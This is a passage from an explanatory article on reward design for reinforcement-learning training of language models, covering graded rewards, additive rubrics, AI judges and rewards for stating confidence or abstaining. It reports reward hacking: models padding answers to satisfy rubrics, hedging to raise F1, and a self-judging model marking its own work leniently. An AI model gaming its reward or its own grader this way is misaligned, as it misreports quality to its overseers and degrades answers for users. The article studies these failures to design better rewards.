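The six levels can also reward centring a click more than hitting the button at all. Moving a click from just outside a button to just inside raises the reward by 0.2, but moving it from the inner edge to the centre can raise it by 0.9, although both of those clicks work. Rewarding the centre provides a safety margin, but Feizi and colleagues measure depth inside the element as a share of half the element's diameter. If that means the diagonal, as it usually does, the centre of a button 200 pixels wide and 20 high earns only 0.1, because it is 10 pixels from the nearest edge, while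 the centre of a square button earns 1. Long, thin buttons would then have much less influence on training than square ones.

For tasks where the answer is a box, the usual measure is intersection over union, the area that two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. If the correct box is a 100-pixel square and the model's box is 20 pixels too far to the right, the score is 0.67. The same error scores 0.90 for a 400-pixel square and 0 for a 20-pixel one, so the score depends on the size of the error relative to the box. Boxes that don't overlap score 0 however far apart they are.

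In *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, a book about training runs on one or a few processors, Verma (2026) used this reward to teach a model to draw a box around an object such as "the red cup on the left". The average overlap rose from 0.32 to 0.88 in 44 updates, then fell to 0.79 by update 84. Verma did not train with a binary reward for comparison.

Verma also argues that overlap is hard to exploit, because the only way to raise it is to locate the object better. This largely holds even when the model is unsure which object is meant. If the candidates do not overlap, a box drawn around several of them never scores higher on average than the right box for the likeliest one. For separate objects, overlap therefore rewards choosing the likeliest one, as exact match does, but it also gives credit for a box that is slightly off.

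### Text

A text's meaning can reverse after a small change or survive a complete rewording. Suppose the correct repair to a program is the line `if n <= limit:`. The line `if n < limit:` is one character away and has an edit similarity of 0.93, but it gives the wrong result whenever n equals the limit. The line `if not n > limit:` does the same as the correct one for ordinary numbers, but its edit similarity is only 0.71, so a reward based on similarity would be higher for the faulty repair.

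*SWE-RL* (2025), a method for training models to fix software, nevertheless rewards similarity to the repair that human developers wrote. This is attractive because most repairs can be written in many ways, so exact match would almost never give a reward, and because running tests requires a working copy of each project. Verma lists overfitting to the reference repair as a risk of such rewards. The earlier experiment, in which training on ROUGE-L made long answers worse, is another reason for caution.

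Question-answering systems often use F1, which combines the share of the answer's words that appear in the reference with the share of the reference's words that appear in the answer. If Paris and Rome are equally likely to be correct, naming one city scores an average F1 of 0.5. Answering "Paris, Rome" always scores 0.67, because half of its words are right and it leaves out nothing, but it is never an exact match. A model that learned to hedge like this would get a higher reward but lower exact-match accuracy.

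Next-word prediction has the same difficulty, because several words are usually acceptable and the training text contains only one of them. *BOW* (Shen, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compared two rewards for models that reason about the next word before predicting it. With the binary reward, the model named one word and earned 1 only if its first token matched the text. With the soft reward, the model described what could plausibly come next. A second language model read only that description, and the reward was the probability it gave to the actual next word.

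Shen and colleagues trained two models with GRPO on about 45,000 passages and tested them on ten multiple-choice benchmarks of reasoning and knowledge. These are the average percentages of correct answers:

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69.7 | 67.1 |
| Binary reward | 66.4 | 61.5 |
| Soft reward | 69.7 | 68.2 |
| Soft reward with a penalty for narrowness | 70.8 | 67.4 |

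Under exact scoring, the soft reward led to scores 3 to 7 points higher than the binary reward did, mostly because training with the binary reward lowered scores. The soft reward improved scores by at most about one point over no training. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the reward, because the two groups of models learned to write different things and the second language model was never given the original passage.

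Neither approach clearly won when the researchers tested next-word prediction itself on five benchmarks rewritten for the purpose. The version with the penalty, the only version they tested, trailed the binary reward by an average of 0.9 points on the Qwen model and led by 1.4 on the Llama model.

The penalty was necessary because the soft reward does not favour an honest account of the possibilities. Suppose a passage describes a hospital worker, and the next word is "nurse" with probability 0.6 and "doctor" with probability 0.4. A description that leads the second model to exactly those probabilities earns 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52 on average. A description that points only to "nurse" earns 0.6. Although the reward is graded, it favours the mode. (Rewarding the logarithm of the probability would favour the honest description.)

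Shen and colleagues saw descriptions shrink to a few candidate words during training. Their penalty grows as the second model's predictions from the description move away from its predictions from the original passage. On a test of ambiguous references, the Qwen model handled 79% of cases correctly with the penalty, compared with 51% with the soft reward alone and 56% with the binary reward. Human judges also preferred the descriptions produced with the penalty for completeness. But when they chose the description that best matched the word they expected, they picked the one produced with the penalty 41% of the time, compared with 81% for the soft reward alone.

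### A steady reward and falling accuracy

Verma's book gives an example of a graded reward going wrong. A 4-billion-parameter model learned to answer questions by searching a collection of documents. Verma writes that its F1 reward held at 0.50 while its exact-match accuracy fell from 26.8% to 19.9%.

Later chapters make the case less clear, because F1 was only one of five terms added together in the reward. The other four rewarded basing the answer on the retrieved documents and penalized tool calls, repeated searches and badly formed commands. These terms counted whether or not the answer was right, so the model could make up for worse answers by avoiding the penalties. By update 1,000 it was making about one search per question and its total reward had gone up. The collapse that followed happened again after Verma doubled the model's maximum output length, which suggests that the output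 limit was not the cause.

The drop in accuracy is therefore better evidence against adding up independent terms than against measuring distance. A separate run with F1 alone comes closer to testing distance, and it failed too. The model made more and more tool calls, and Verma stopped the run at about update 600. Verma blames the fact that the reward didn't penalize searching. An exact-match reward doesn't penalize searching either, so it might have failed in the same way.

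Despite these failures, Verma recommends continuous rewards wherever possible, provided that a higher reward always requires a better answer, mainly because binary rewards give too little signal. In one run training a 32-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics, about 70% of updates had no effect because every attempt in the batch was wrong. Verma accepts a binary reward when a task is truly pass or fail and the model already succeeds some of the time. Feizi and colleagues' models were in that position because they could hit most of their targets before reinforcement learning began, and grading their misses made no measurable difference.

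## What do rubrics that add up points teach?

A medical question usually has no single reference answer to measure distance from and no tests that a program could run. For such tasks, developers often write a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer. A second language model, the judge, marks each criterion as met or not met, and the training program combines these verdicts into one reward, usually by adding up points. Each verdict is binary, but the total gives partial credit.

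Learned reward models are an older solution. Such a model reads an answer and outputs a single graded number, although the data behind it are usually binary: people see two answers and choose the better one. Training then fits the numbers to

P(people prefer A to B) = σ(r_A − r_B)

where r_A and r_B are the rewards of the two answers. This is the Rasch model with the rival answer's reward in place of the question's difficulty. A difference of 1 means that people would choose A 73% of the time, which may not reflect how much better A is.

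With a rubric, developers can at least see which criteria earned the points, but training can exploit flaws in both rubrics and learned reward models. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 finding by Gao, Schulman and Hilton that, during training with a learned reward model, the true quality of the answers rises and then falls. It reports the same pattern with rubrics.

### Adding points or requiring every criterion

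If s is 1 for a criterion that the answer meets and 0 otherwise, and w is the criterion's weight, the additive reward is

reward = Σ(w × s) / Σw

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) compares this with conjunctive scoring, which sorts the criteria into groups and gives credit for a group only if the answer meets all of its criteria:

group score = s₁ × s₂ × … × sₙ

reward = Σ(group weight × group score) / Σ(group weights)

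A group's weight is the sum of its criteria's weights. (Rubrics can also include faults to avoid. These have negative weights under addition, and under conjunction an answer must avoid them to pass the group.)

Suppose a parent writes "My baby has a fever", and the rubric has three equally weighted criteria: the answer should state clearly when the baby needs urgent care, recommend fluids, and explain how to take a temperature. Conjunctive scoring puts all three in one group.

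| What the answer contains | Additive reward | Conjunctive reward |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent care only | 0.33 | 0 |
| Fluids and temperature only | 0.67 | 0 |
| All three | 1 | 1 |

Adding up points gives the answer that omits the urgent advice a higher score than the answer that includes it. Requiring every criterion to be met gives both answers 0, so it can't favour the wrong one, but if every rollout in a group is incomplete, they all score 0 and the group gives no training signal.

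The two methods also reward improvement differently. Suppose the model covers urgent care 20% of the time and each of the other two points 90% of the time, independently. Under addition, making the model 10 percentage points more likely to meet any criterion raises the expected reward by 0.033. Under conjunction, the same improvement raises it by 0.1 times the chance that the answer meets the other two criteria. The increase is 0.081 for urgent care and 0.018 for fluids.

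Addition therefore gives the same reward for a hard medical decision as for a stock reminder about fluids, and the reminder is easier to learn. Conjunction rewards improvement most on whichever criterion in the group the model is worst at. That is also the most important criterion in this example, but it may not be in others.

### Higher scores and worse medical answers

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* used GRPO to train Qwen3-4B for 300 updates on medical questions, most with rubrics of 20 to 30 criteria. It then measured the model's coverage and appropriateness on HealthBench, a collection of 5,000 health conversations. Coverage is the score on the detailed criteria written for each conversation, which resemble the training rubrics. Appropriateness is the score on separate criteria, agreed on by physicians and kept out of training, such as whether the answer refers an emergency clearly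 enough.

With the additive reward, coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Most of the fall came early. In a repeat of the training, appropriateness fell from 55.8 to 35.9 within 50 updates.

After training, the model's answers were about four times as long as before. Its reply to the message "My baby has a fever" was 10,890 characters long and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that message. One criterion is that a referral should not be so wordy that it could distract the user from seeking care.

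The incentive was visible before training. The researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical questions and recorded the change in the additive reward, which ranged from 0 to 100. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9 points, less than the 1.1-point change from a harmless paraphrase.

Their remedy, ProRubric, uses a language model to sort each rubric's criteria into two to five groups that follow the stages of a consultation, such as ruling out an emergency. It rewrites each group as a short description and adds a condition that makes the whole group fail, such as delaying urgent care. These are the results for ProRubric and several variants, averaged over three training runs:

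| Training reward | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Additive | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Same criteria, grouped but not reworded | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Same criteria, one overall score from 1 to 10 | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| ProRubric | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| ProRubric with partial credit for each group | 35.1 | 36.3 |
| ProRubric with a single group | 33.5 | 36.9 |

Grouping the criteria without changing their wording recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness, which is good evidence that adding up separate verdicts caused part of the loss.

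It is weaker evidence for binary scoring, because partial credit for each group of criteria did about as well as all-or-nothing credit, and so did a single graded score for the whole list. In all the successful rewards, the judge considers related criteria together. Putting all the criteria into one binary group left about two thirds of the rollout groups with no signal.

ProRubric also left most of the damage unrepaired. Its model still scored 17 points lower on appropriateness than the untrained model. The reward still adds up points across groups, so extra material raises the total. Answers averaged 9,800 characters, up from 3,000 before training.

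Ordinary fine-tuning on example answers did much better on this measure. It matched ProRubric's coverage and raised appropriateness to 66.3, although accuracy on MedQA, a medical exam benchmark, fell by 5.7 points. Each example was the best of six answers by rubric score. Using a rubric to choose among a few answers may therefore be fairly safe, unlike training for hundreds of updates to raise the score.

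### Length, judges and training penalties

To test whether answer length was the cause, the researchers halved the maximum length during training. The additive model's answers became 42% shorter, but its appropriateness barely changed, at 27.1.

GPT-5.6-luna ranked the models in nearly the same order as DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which did the main grading, so errors by the main judge are a less likely explanation. GPT-5.6-luna scored the untrained model at 33.7, the additive model at 14.4 and ProRubric's model at 20.3. With this judge, grouping without rewording scored 22.4, slightly above ProRubric. When the two judges compared whole answers without seeing any rubric, both picked the untrained model over the additive one more often, in 66% and 94% of the pairs with a clear winner.

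The researchers also tried a penalty for moving away from the original model. With the strongest penalty, the additive model kept an appropriateness of 49.3, but its coverage was only 28.4, so it had learned little. A weaker penalty separated the two rewards more clearly:

| Reward, with the weaker penalty | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| Additive | 27.7 | 27.9 |
| ProRubric | 30.5 | 48.0 |

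All of these scores come from AI judges. On HealthBench's test of graders, DeepSeek-V4-Pro agreed with physicians almost as well as the average physician (0.62 against 0.65, where 1 is perfect agreement). But it was clearly worse than the average physician at judging how complex an answer should be (0.45 against 0.57), which is a concern when the main complaint is that answers contain too much.

### Science and writing

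The harm depended on the subject. To compare subjects, the researchers scored answers on four general criteria, such as whether an answer deals with the main request first and includes only useful material. Here is how much each reward changed that score from the untrained model's:

| Subject | Additive | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | −28.9 | −15.6 |
| Science | −11.2 | −3.7 |
| Dialogue | −7.1 | −0.3 |
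| Writing | +16.0 | +24.3 |

Science rubrics often require a derivation, which a model cannot satisfy by only naming a term. Naming an item left the reward unchanged in 195 of 300 tests. But correct, unrequested material still earned points, so answers still got longer. Grouping the science criteria without rewording them recovered at most 3.2 points, so in science the wording of the criteria mattered as well as the adding up of points.

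The judges disagreed about whether training had made the science answers worse. When they compared whole answers, DeepSeek-V4-Pro almost always preferred the additive model's, while GPT-5.6-luna preferred the untrained model's in 90% of decided pairs. The additive model's answers were more complete but less focused, and the judges seem to have weighed those qualities differently. On ResearchQA, a benchmark where broad coverage is the aim, the additive reward led to a score of 62.9 and ProRubric to 61.1.

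The researchers do not know why writing improved. Both the tasks and the rubrics differed between subjects, so four subjects are too few to tell whether the tasks or the rubrics explain the improvement.

### Judge errors and missing criteria

A high rubric score can be wrong because the judge gives credit for something the answer lacks, or because the rubric leaves out something that matters. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues measured these two problems separately in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026). They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions with an additive reward, using either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). A panel of three leading models then marked the same answers against the same rubrics.

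Every 25 updates, they took the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met and calculated the share, by weight, that all three panel members rejected. With the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 28% and did not trend upwards.

The weak judge made about seven times as many such errors, but both judges made the same kinds. In about a third of the errors, the judge accepted an answer that met only one of a criterion's two requirements. In others, the judge gave credit for a claim that the answer only implied, or for covering the right topic without making the required point. Conjunctive groups may be vulnerable to the first kind of error, because the judge has to check that several things are all present.

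Better judging did not solve the problem of missing criteria. When the panel used the rubric, it preferred the model given medical training with the strong judge over the original model on 85.8% of questions. Without the rubric, the panel preferred the original on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, completeness improved by 1.07 points, but conciseness fell by 2.91, relevance by 1.10 and factual correctness by 0.85.

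The content of the rubrics may be the reason. In a sample of 12,956 criteria, 90.2% of the weight was for including something, and only 8.6% was for being correct or leaving something out. Training raised the share of the first kind of criteria that the model met from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of the second kind fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. This is a correlation, and Mahmoud and colleagues ran each configuration only once.

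They attribute the reversal to incomplete rubrics, while *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes it to adding up points. An experiment in that paper supports both explanations. The researchers added one criterion to every medical rubric, requiring the answer to address the question, stay within its scope and suit the person asking. Appropriateness rose from 26.0 to 34.2 with the additive reward, almost as large a gain as grouping produced, and from 36.8 to 43.1 with ProRubric. However, some improvement was to be expected because the new criterion resembles what the physicians' criteria measure.

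### Leaving out criteria at random

Yang and colleagues tried to make rubrics harder to exploit without rewriting them. At each update, their method leaves out a random selection of each rubric's criteria, so a model that opens every answer with a tidy summary to satisfy "well organised" gets credit for it only some of the time. All rollouts for a question are scored on the same remaining criteria, which keeps their rewards comparable.

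On average, this leaves the direction of the advantage unchanged before GRPO's rescaling, but it adds noise, especially for rollouts whose lead depends on one heavily weighted criterion. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition for why the method works but have not proved it is the cause.

They trained Qwen3-8B with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and used Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model, to score the trained model's answers on separate benchmarks. The "late" columns are averages over updates 400 to 600.

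| Share of criteria ignored | Medicine, best | Medicine, late | Science, best | Science, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Randomly omitting criteria slowed the decline but didn't stop it. Ignoring 60% of the criteria was slightly worse than ignoring none, probably because too few remained to cover what makes an answer good. Giving more weight to the criteria that best distinguished the rollouts also backfired, with a late medical score of 27.0.

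Rubrics often contain near-duplicate criteria, which weaken the method. If three criteria reward the same thing and each has a 50% chance of omission, all three are omitted together only 12.5% of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore also tried omitting similar criteria as a block, which further improved late scores in both subjects and at all three model sizes.

In medicine, stopping early would have worked about as well as random omission, since the best scores were nearly equal. But it is hard to know when to stop, because the training judge's score kept rising after quality had peaked, and the stronger judge cost about 20 times as much to use.

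Mahmoud and colleagues found a warning sign that is easier to measure. They had the model write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then measured how much the probability it assigned to those answers dropped when the rubric was removed. This gap shrinks as the model learns what the rubric requires. In all four main runs, the gap was smallest within 100 updates of the peak in the panel's scores.

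### Requiring evidence and essential criteria

*MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) examines cases where a judge gives credit for something the answer doesn't contain. In one example, a patient asks how often to have checkups after a stent procedure, and the rubric requires a question about where the patient lives. The answer only mentions that guidelines vary by region, but the judge marks the criterion as met.

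To find out how common this is, they took 1,000 answers that had earned credit for a criterion and had GPT-5.5 delete everything that satisfied the criterion. As judges, GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0% of cases and GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8%. When GPT-5.5 deleted only generic statements instead, the judges gave credit in 93.1% and 95.0% of cases, respectively. The judges therefore usually gave credit even without the relevant content, although some deletions may have left traces of it.

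In their method, the judge gives each criterion three scores between 0 and 1: whether the answer satisfies it, whether the required content is present, and whether the evidence supports it. The credit is the lowest of the three:

credit = min(satisfaction, coverage, support)

A confident but empty reassurance might score 0.9, 0.1 and 0.5, and would earn 0.1, the lowest of the three. This graded score does not let a strong point make up for a weak one within a criterion. The totals for different criteria are still added together, so a response can still trade one criterion for another.

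The full method also rewrites unclear criteria, changes their weights during training and adds a reward for answers from which a small model can recover the key facts. With Qwen3-4B, its accuracy on the harder part of HealthBench was 13.0, compared with 10.6 for ordinary GRPO. Removing the evidence checks lowered accuracy by 1.2 points, while keeping the criteria's wording and weights fixed lowered it by 3.2. But Dr. GRPO, a variant that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, reached 13.3 without any of these changes. Fan and Yoon trained each configuration only once, so small differences may be due to chance.

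Another option is to require only the criteria that matter most. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) labels each criterion as essential or additional. The reward is 0 if an answer fails any essential criterion or only partly meets two or more of them, and otherwise a weighted sum. If urgent care is the essential criterion in the fever example, the three answers in the table earn 0.33, 0 and 1. This ranks them sensibly, which neither simply adding up points nor requiring every criterion does.

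Where possible, the method also leaves the final verdict to an ordinary program instead of the judge. A language model extracts a value from the answer, such as a time or a number, without seeing the reference, and the program compares that value with the reference. In a test with answers designed to fool the grader, hiding the reference reduced the share that wrongly got credit from 22.4% to 18.0%.

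Yu and colleagues trained an image-reading model on three collections of problems. Its average score over 15 benchmarks was 0.8 to 1.7 points higher than that of the same model trained only on whether the final answer was right. They did not compare the essential criteria with a plain sum of points, so the gain may have come from other parts of the method.

### When a checklist beats a single verdict

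Partial credit is most useful when the judge is unreliable and every item on the list is necessary. *Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026) studied instructions such as writing exactly three bullet points about Paris without using the word "travel". An answer that meets two of the three requirements earns 2/3 instead of 0.

Averaging several verdicts also reduces noise. A single yes-or-no verdict has a variance of up to 0.25, while the average of K independent verdicts has a variance of at most 0.25/K, or 0.05 for five items. But averaging adds bias, because incomplete answers earn credit they would not get under a strict test. Dash and colleagues prove that a checklist brings the update closer to the ideal one if the noise it removes outweighs the bias it adds. Judges' errors on different items are probably related, which would reduce the benefit.

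They trained Cohere's Command R7B model and tested it on IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check. The model scored 73.9% before this training.

| Judge during training | Checklist with partial credit | One pass-or-fail verdict |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 84.2% | 80.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85.0% | 85.6% |

Partial credit helped with the weaker judge and made little difference with the stronger one, as the theory predicts. The weaker judge had recognised only 48% of fully correct answers when it gave each answer a single verdict, but 87% of met requirements when it judged them individually.

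These checklists differ from the medical rubrics in ways that probably made adding up points safer. Most had between five and eight items, and the model that wrote them was told to leave out anything not essential to a correct answer. Mentioning Paris more often earns nothing extra, and a needless paragraph could break a length limit. IFEval also tests the same types of instruction used in training, so it would not reveal the kind of harm that the physicians' criteria did.

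Checklist quality mattered a great deal. After 200 updates with the weaker judge, the model reached 82.4% with checklists written by DeepSeek-R1, but only 75.1% with those written by the original Command R7B. When the model in training acted as its own judge, it could raise its reward by marking more leniently. Without safeguards, its IFEval score fell to 55.1% within 400 updates. Training it on correctly labelled verdicts and penalising undeserved approval prevented the collapse, but the best version reached only 77.0%.

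## Does right-or-wrong marking teach models to guess?

A model that doesn't know an answer can guess or say "I don't know". Under a binary score, a right answer earns 1, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0. Any guess that might be right therefore has a higher expected score than "I don't know". For example, a guess with a 1% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.01.

### Two claims about false answers

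Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that this incentive to guess helps explain why language models state falsehoods with confidence. In one example, they asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

Suppose two models can each answer 60 out of 100 questions correctly without guessing. One leaves the remaining 40 blank, while the other guesses and gets 4 of them right. Under binary scoring, the model that guesses scores 64 and the one that leaves blanks scores 60. If a point were deducted for each wrong answer, the model that guesses would score 28 and the other would still score 60.

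Kalai and colleagues looked at ten influential benchmarks, including GPQA, MMLU-Pro, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam. Nine used a binary score as their main metric and gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, rates replies from 1 to 10, but its instructions suggest that a reply admitting ignorance could score lower than a fair reply containing false statements. Kalai and colleagues conclude that adding a few special tests for false statements would achieve little while the best-known benchmarks still reward guessing.

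Kalai and colleagues also prove, separately from their claim about marking, that a model pretrained to imitate text will make errors even if the text contains none. A model that generates only true statements could also be used to tell true statements from false ones, so generating them is at least as hard as telling them apart. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no learnable pattern. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, a model fresh from pretraining should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The proof assumes that the model's probabilities are roughly calibrated, and a model that always said "I don't know" would avoid the errors.

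Changing how benchmarks score answers would not remove this source of error. The claim about benchmarks concerns the next stage, where developers could train a model to admit ignorance but have a reason not to. Kalai and colleagues did not train any models to test this argument about incentives.

### Penalties in human exams

Exams for people have the same problem, so some deduct marks for wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues cite India's JEE, NEET and GATE exams and earlier versions of the American SAT and GRE as examples.

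In a multiple-choice exam with k options per question, the classic deduction is 1/(k − 1) of a mark. A blind guess is right with probability 1/k, so its expected score is

1/k − ((k − 1)/k) × 1/(k − 1) = 0

With five options, the penalty for a wrong answer is a quarter of a mark. This removes the benefit of blind guessing, but a pupil who can rule out two options should still guess among the other three, for an expected gain of 1/6 of a mark.

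A penalty for wrong answers can be unfair to cautious pupils. Suppose two pupils can each rule out two options on 30 questions. The bolder one guesses every time and gains five marks on average, while the cautious one leaves them all blank and gains nothing. They know the same amount but score differently, so the exam partly measures their attitude to risk. Reinforcement learning maximises the average reward, so in theory a trained model would guess whenever guessing raises that average.

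Confidence-weighted marking asks test-takers how sure they are and raises the stakes for confident answers. Here is one possible scheme:

| Stated confidence | Marks if right | Marks if wrong | Best choice if the chance of being right is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1 | 0 | below 67% |
| Medium | 2 | −2 | 67% to 80% |
| High | 3 | −6 | above 80% |

A pupil who is 70% sure of an answer can expect an average of 0.7 marks for choosing "low" confidence, 0.8 for "medium" and 0.3 for "high". The pupil therefore has a reason to report their confidence honestly, provided that they can judge their chance of being right and want the highest average mark.

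### Choosing a confidence threshold

A larger penalty can discourage all guesses below a chosen level of confidence, t. Suppose a right answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t). If the chance of being right is p, the expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

This is positive only if p is greater than t. The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 50%, 3 points for 75% and 9 points for 90%. (Kalai and colleagues print 2 points for 75%, but their formula gives 3.) When t = 1/k, the penalty is the classic exam deduction.

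Giving partial credit for "I don't know" has the same effect. If a right answer scores 1, a wrong one 0 and "I don't know" t, answering has the higher expected score only when p, the probability of being right, is greater than t.

Kalai and colleagues propose adding such penalties to existing benchmarks and stating the threshold in each question's instructions. A single model can then adapt to the stated threshold and do well under all of the penalties. With a hidden threshold, a model that declines to answer more often does better under some penalties, while one that answers more often does better under others.

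AA-Omniscience, a well-known test of factual knowledge, already penalises errors by deducting one point for each wrong answer. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reports that at least 33 of the slightly more than 36 models in the benchmark's 2025 results had negative scores. Those models must have given more wrong answers than right ones.

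### Rewarding honest confidence

Instead of setting one threshold, a developer can have the model state its confidence and reward it for being honest. A proper scoring rule is a score for stated confidence whose expected value is best when the confidence equals the true probability. The Brier score is one. If an answer is right with probability p and the model states confidence q, its expected squared error is

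p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

Changing q affects only the first term, which is zero when q = p. Absolute error, by contrast, is not a proper score. A model that is right 70% of the time has an expected absolute error of 0.42 if it states 70%, but only 0.30 if it states 100%.

A Brier score alone makes a poor training reward, because a model can get a perfect score by giving an answer that is sure to be wrong and stating 0% confidence. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, therefore add it to the ordinary reward for correctness:

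reward = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. This is the Decision Score that Artificial Analysis uses as a metric, before rescaling to run from 0 to 100. A wrong answer costs 0.81 at 90% confidence but nothing at 0%.

When the model states its confidence honestly, the expected reward is p − p(1 − p) = p². This rises with p, so the model should still choose the answer most likely to be right. The same isn't true of every proper scoring rule. The logarithmic score penalises a right answer by −log q and a wrong one by −log(1 − q), which has no upper limit. The table shows the expected reward for an honest model when each score is added to correctness:

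| Chance of being right | Correctness only | With the Brier score | With the log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.10 | 0.01 | −0.23 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 | −0.19 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.30 |
| 100% | 1 | 1 | 1 |

When the reward adds a log score for honestly stated confidence to correctness, an answer that is certain to be wrong has a higher expected reward than one with a 50% chance of being right. A real attempt does better than a deliberately wrong answer only if its chance of being right is above about 65%. Giving correctness more weight lowers this threshold, but never to zero.

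Damani and colleagues tested this on a toy task. A model saw up to five draws from an unknown distribution over five options, then could either predict the next draw or give an invalid answer with 0% confidence. With the log score, it gave the invalid answer almost every time. With the Brier score, it kept predicting one of the options and was right 34.4% of the time. The log score did not have this effect on a realistic question-answering task, so the risk depends on the task.

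Under the p² formula, raising the chance of success from 0% to 10% adds only 0.01 to the expected reward, compared with 0.1 under a binary reward, so the formula gives little incentive to improve on the hardest questions. Che and colleagues recommend giving correctness more weight than the Brier score. Doubling its weight makes the same improvement add 0.11.

### Results of training with the Brier reward

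Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each of which requires facts from two paragraphs. They removed one of these paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third, so that the right answer would often be uncertain. They then tested the model on questions with both paragraphs present, and on six datasets not used in training, which covered trivia, mathematics, science and common sense.

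Their main measure, expected calibration error, sorts answers into ten groups by stated confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy.

| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Unfamiliar datasets, accuracy | Unfamiliar datasets, calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Binary reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Binary reward, plus a second model that estimates confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
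| Correctness and Brier score | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The difference in HotpotQA accuracy is well within the margin of error of about 3 points, so training for calibrated confidence lowered accuracy little or not at all. The model trained with the binary reward gave almost every answer a confidence near 100%, so its calibration error of 0.37 is its error rate.

That comparison overstates the advantage of the Brier reward, because the other model was not trained to state its confidence. The version with a second model is a fairer comparison, and it came close to the Brier reward on HotpotQA. When both methods were trained on mathematics instead, each had a calibration error of 0.10 in mathematics.

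These results give only limited support to the idea that binary rewards teach overconfidence. The untrained model was already badly overconfident, and binary training reduced its calibration error on HotpotQA by making it right more often. On unfamiliar datasets, the error rose from 0.40 to 0.46, but it barely changed in repeats with two other models (0.48 before and after for OLMo-2, and 0.28 against 0.29 for Qwen3-8B). So binary training mostly failed to correct existing overconfidence. In both repeats, training with the Brier reward greatly reduced the error on unfamiliar datasets and kept accuracy within 1.5 points of that from binary training.

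The results also varied widely between datasets, which the average doesn't show. On TriviaQA, calibration error was 0.06 with the Brier reward and 0.38 with the binary reward. On CommonsenseQA, the binary reward did better, with an error of 0.09 against 0.30 for the Brier reward. Both models got about 91% of those questions right, so the binary-reward model's constant near-certainty happened to be close to its accuracy, while the Brier-reward model was underconfident. The Brier-reward model's confidence was still more informative, because it tended to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones.

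A calibrated model can still make things up. When asked who won an oceanography prize in 2018, the model trained with the binary reward named the wrong person with 100% confidence, while the model trained with the Brier reward also gave a wrong name, but with 25% confidence. The second model had learned to report low confidence when it guesses, which helps only if the user sees the confidence and takes it into account.

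Other researchers have since built on this reward. *RL-ARC* (2026) also uses the model's confidence in its reasoning. In *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, He, He and colleagues (2026) trained two newer models with the original method and tested them on eight benchmarks. The 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy was 57.4% with the Brier reward and 58.2% with a binary reward. The 30-billion-parameter model's was 64.2% and 64.0%. These results support the original finding that the Brier reward hardly reduces accuracy.

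### Rewards for saying "I don't know"

A simpler approach is to reward the model for abstaining at the right times. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that moderate rewards for abstaining greatly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of accuracy, especially in larger models.

A binary reward can discourage guessing if it does not treat "I don't know" as an error. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) trained Qwen3-8B with such a reward. The model then abstained on 55.2% of the questions in PopQA, a trivia benchmark, mostly ones it would otherwise have got wrong. Its overall accuracy fell by less than 15% in relative terms. The incentive to guess therefore comes from scoring "I don't know" the same as an error, not from having only two scores.

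Rewarding abstention teaches a model less about its confidence than the Brier reward does. Damani and colleagues trained a model that earned 0.5 for abstaining, then told it to answer every question and state its confidence. Its HotpotQA accuracy was 62.1%, the same as with the Brier reward, but its calibration error was 0.31. During training, it had only needed to learn whether its chance of being right was above or below 50%.

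### Models that stop answering

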